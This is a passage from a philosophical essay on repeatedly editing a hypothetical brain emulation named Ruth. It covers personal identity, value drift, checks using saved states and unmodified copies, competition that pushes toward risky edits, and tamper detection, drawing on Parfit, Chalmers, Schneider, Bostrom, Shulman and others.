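or about 37 per cent. She would fall below half at the 69th edit. The answer depends heavily on the size of each loss. With a loss of 0.1 per cent per edit she would keep about 90 per cent, and with a loss of 5 per cent she would keep less than 1 per cent. The losses might also overlap. If all hundred edits affected only her taste in music, the rest of her would survive. Nobody can measure what matters on a single scale, so the 37 per cent is only an illustration of how losses too small to notice can add up.

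Derek Parfit described two relations that could hold between Ruth before and after the edits. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. Continuity needs only "overlapping chains of strong connectedness", in Parfit's words as quoted by Shulman. Ruth at the end is continuous with the original, because each version of her is strongly connected to the next, but only weakly connected to it. Parfit thought connectedness was more important than continuity and came in degrees. On his view, once we know what Ruth has kept and lost, there is no deeper fact about whether she is still the same person.

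Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, is more optimistic about gradual change. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain every month for 100 months with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. It is hard to believe that any one month's operation kills him, and if each version is the same person as the one before, the last must be the same person as the first. Chalmers accepts that one could object that survival comes in degrees, but he finds it very plausible that the man survives. He extends the idea to enhancement, provided that the changes are made one component at a time and preserve reasonable psychological continuity at every stage.

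The extension is weaker than the original argument. After 100 months the man has the same memories and character, and only the material has changed. Ruth runs as software throughout, but her psychology changes. If each version of her is the same person as the one before, then the last is the same person as the first, but being 99 per cent like the one before doesn't make the last 99 per cent like the first. So Chalmers's argument works for Ruth only if a chain of small changes is enough for survival, however different the first and last versions are.

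Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, doubts that anyone has a theory of identity that could reassure Ruth. She starts with an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. A general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If sharing memories is what makes two people the same, we get a contradiction, because the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general isn't the boy. The usual answer is to rely on a chain of memories instead of direct ones, as Parfit's continuity does.

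Schneider also worries that a person might not survive being enhanced, and this is harder to answer. Wiping someone's childhood memories would clearly remove something essential, and routine repair of ageing cells wouldn't, but most enhancements fall in between. She asks whether a person would survive the addition of a working-memory chip or a sense like a bat's echolocation, and thinks that theories of personal identity give no clear answer. Without a better theory, she writes, pursuing superintelligence may be an "alluring path to suicide". Changes that resemble the brain's natural ones might be safe, but the enhancements people most want wouldn't resemble them.

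Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who accepts moderate enhancement, objects to radical enhancement even if the person survives it. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he compares it to what happens in the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with duplicates that feel no emotion. Someone about to become a duplicate might know that she would be content as one, but she would still have good reason to run away, because she has to decide by what she values now. Suppose Ruth loves playing the piano with three old friends. After a hundred edits, she may find the music childish and her friends dull. She might be glad of the change, but Agar would say that this doesn't settle whether she should agree to it now.

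### Growing up, and growing beyond human

The obvious reply to Agar is that everyone changes like this. A six-year-old who loves dinosaurs and wants to live with her parents for ever will probably lose both desires, and few adults regret it. A man of 77 may have few of the tastes, habits and opinions he had at 14, yet hardly anyone would say that the boy had died. So a low figure for Ruth doesn't prove that she has died.

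Growing up also changes a person's values, but mostly through experiences the child can think about, and billions of people have gone through it and turned out acceptably. An edit can change a value without giving the person any reason for the change, and there is no record of how a hundred such edits turn out.

In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives could be extremely good, and that people alive today could have reason to want them. He calls someone posthuman if their health, thinking or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any human could reach today without new technology. A person who could think more clearly and feel more deeply might enjoy music, friendship and ideas in ways we can't imagine, much as a child can't imagine what adults get from a novel.

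He expects a person to survive best if the changes are gradual, add abilities without removing old ones, and leave most of her memories, basic desires and relationships in place. She should also choose each step freely and competently. He doesn't claim that every route is safe for identity. If the edits met these conditions, Ruth would still be able to enjoy the piano, and Agar's objection would be much weaker. Free and competent choice is the hardest condition to meet, because the 50th edit needs the consent of a mind that 49 earlier edits have altered. If one of those made her too fond of being edited, her consent to later edits would mean very little.

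### What saved states can repair

Restoring a saved state can undo a sudden breakdown, as it could with a simulated drug. Slow changes are harder to undo because the operator first has to notice them, and how soon that happens depends on which version of the emulation the operator compares with the current one.

Suppose an operator makes a hundred edits, each altering her by 1 per cent, and the tests can detect only differences of 5 per cent or more. She will pass every test if the operator compares her with the version just before each edit, but will fail by the sixth edit if the comparison is with the original. Keeping the original for comparison is therefore far better than relying on recent backups. If a single edit caused the trouble, the operator can find it in at most seven comparisons by testing the version halfway through the edits, then the version halfway through whichever half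 contains the fault, and so on. This search cannot isolate a single cause when the trouble comes from all the edits together.

The operator may notice a change too late to undo it easily. Suppose eight years have passed, and Ruth says she likes who she has become. Restoring the original against her wishes would end the only Ruth running and erase everything she had learned since the edits. The operator could instead run both, but the changed Ruth would still exist, with whatever values the edits had given her.

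Before the first edit, Ruth could sign an instruction that the operator must wake her original self every year and let that self choose whether to continue. In the imagined case of the manic patient, the doctors did something similar when they asked him to decide with the stimulator off. But he was choosing his own future treatment, while Ruth's original would be choosing for someone who might share little with her. Parfit's view implies that greater changes to Ruth would give the original a stronger reason to want them reversed but a weaker claim to decide.

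Shulman describes a way to prevent drift in values altogether. An operator thoroughly tests the loyalties of one saved state, including in staged situations, then runs copies of it briefly and replaces each one with a fresh copy before its values can change. This could work for guards or clerks, but not for a mind meant to keep learning and improving, because each replacement would erase what it had learned.

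### Asking an unmodified copy

An unmodified copy of Ruth would know her values better than any psychologist would. The operator could run the copy alongside the enhanced Ruth, give both the same moral dilemmas and have the copy check the enhanced Ruth's answers for anything that seemed wrong.

But the unmodified Ruth would also change over ten years with different friends and work, so the edits wouldn't explain every difference between the two. The operator could run 20 unmodified copies for the same period and measure how far they drifted apart. If the edited Ruth ended up well outside their range, the edits would be the likely cause. A copy fresh from storage would avoid the drift, but it would know nothing about the last ten years.

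A deeper weakness is that the copy may not understand what it is judging. In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik imagine superintelligent people who say they have solved the great problems of philosophy. The answers seem obvious to them but are gibberish to unenhanced people, who can't tell whether their own minds are too limited or the enhanced minds have gone wrong. Enhancing themselves to find out wouldn't help if enhancement causes the mistake. A much cleverer Ruth might also be able to talk her copy into approving almost anything.

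A chain of earlier versions judging later ones could help. The version from the 90th edit could examine the one from the 100th, the version from the 80th could examine the one from the 90th, and so on back to the original. Each would only have to understand a mind slightly cleverer than itself. But small concessions could build up along the chain just as small edits do, so the original should still see the final result.

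### Why people might accept the risk anyway

Ruth can take ten years and check every step because nobody is competing with her. Shulman expects most emulations to face competition. As long as an emulation earns more than its computing costs, someone will profit by making another copy, so copying continues until wages fall to the cost of computing. If an edit then raises productivity but also makes insanity or a change of values more likely, competition could force people to adopt it.

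Suppose an emulation costs $100 a day to run and earns $100 a day. A company finds an edit that makes its copies 10 per cent more productive but drives 2 per cent of them insane each year. It can then do $100 worth of work for about $91. Once its rivals use the edit too, the price of that work falls to about $91, and an unedited mind loses about $9 a day. The insanity costs the company little, because it can replace a sick copy from a saved state, so most of the harm falls on the copies. Professional cyclists faced similar pressure in the 1990s, when many took the banned hormone EPO because they couldn't keep up with riders who did.

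Competition would also eliminate some bad edits, because an accountant who hallucinates would do the job badly and customers would pay extra for reliable work. But this protects minds only against damage that shows up in their output. A worker who has stopped caring about everything except work might be more profitable than before, even if their employer has no reward switch to control them with.

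The same pressure could act on beliefs about identity. Schneider and Mandik contrast metaphysical caution with "metaphysical daring", which means betting that a person survives a transformation when nobody can be sure. They report Mandik's argument that daring minds, which copy themselves freely, could outnumber cautious ones. Most people in a future society might then think radical editing is harmless, whether or not it is, because those who doubted it made fewer copies of themselves.

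Governments could license edits as they license medicines, requiring long trials and independent checks of values as well as performance. They could also make companies pay for the harm an edit does, including the harm to the 2 per cent who became ill. Either rule would reduce the advantage of a risky edit within one country. Competition between countries is harder to control, because an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks and a short lead could be decisive.

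Shulman suggests that emulations could enforce a treaty themselves. Each country would supply joint inspection teams with copies of officials it trusted. The teams would send only short, public messages, and operators would regularly return the inspectors to saved states so they couldn't carry secrets home or slowly change sides. He acknowledges that the same methods could support a permanent dictatorship, with one incorruptible official watching every citizen. The proposal also requires a way to verify an inspector's values, the problem that the unmodified copy was supposed to solve.

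### Changes made by somebody else

An emulation may not get to choose its edits. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that an emulation's mental states can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". A thief could also copy the emulation without its knowledge. Chomanski compares this vulnerability to a device hidden in someone's body that lets another person alter their intelligence and mood, or kill them, by pressing a button. Creating a person in that position would be acceptable if everyone were perfectly just, and plainly wrong in a world of sadists. In the real world, he argues, whether it is acceptable depends on what institutions prevent people from doing.

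He thinks protection should come from several competing institutions. A person is less vulnerable if they can get what they need from many independent suppliers, so an emulation that can move to another host is safer than one that only a single company or government will run. This conflicts with the strong central control that might be needed to stop a race to adopt risky edits. A reasonable compromise might combine common rules about which edits are allowed with a right to leave any host.

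Rights are of limited use if the computers aren't secure. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but could destabilise world politics if that power is easy to steal. They tentatively favour developing emulation as open-source software, which outsiders can inspect for flaws. They also warn that openness could make things worse if computers can never be made secure, presumably because attackers could study the same code.

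Some kinds of tampering would be easy to detect. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, would change if even one synapse in a saved state were altered. A running mind changes constantly, so its hash would too. To check for tampering during a run, an operator could record everything the emulation perceived and the random numbers the simulation used. Someone independent could later rerun the same period from the last verified state. If nobody had interfered, the second run would end in exactly the same state as the first. This would roughly double the computation needed to run the mind, though spot checks would require less.

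Someone other than the emulation and its host would have to control the checks. A competent attacker would alter Ruth so that she welcomed the change and saw no need for an investigation, and a dishonest host could claim that she had simply changed her mind.
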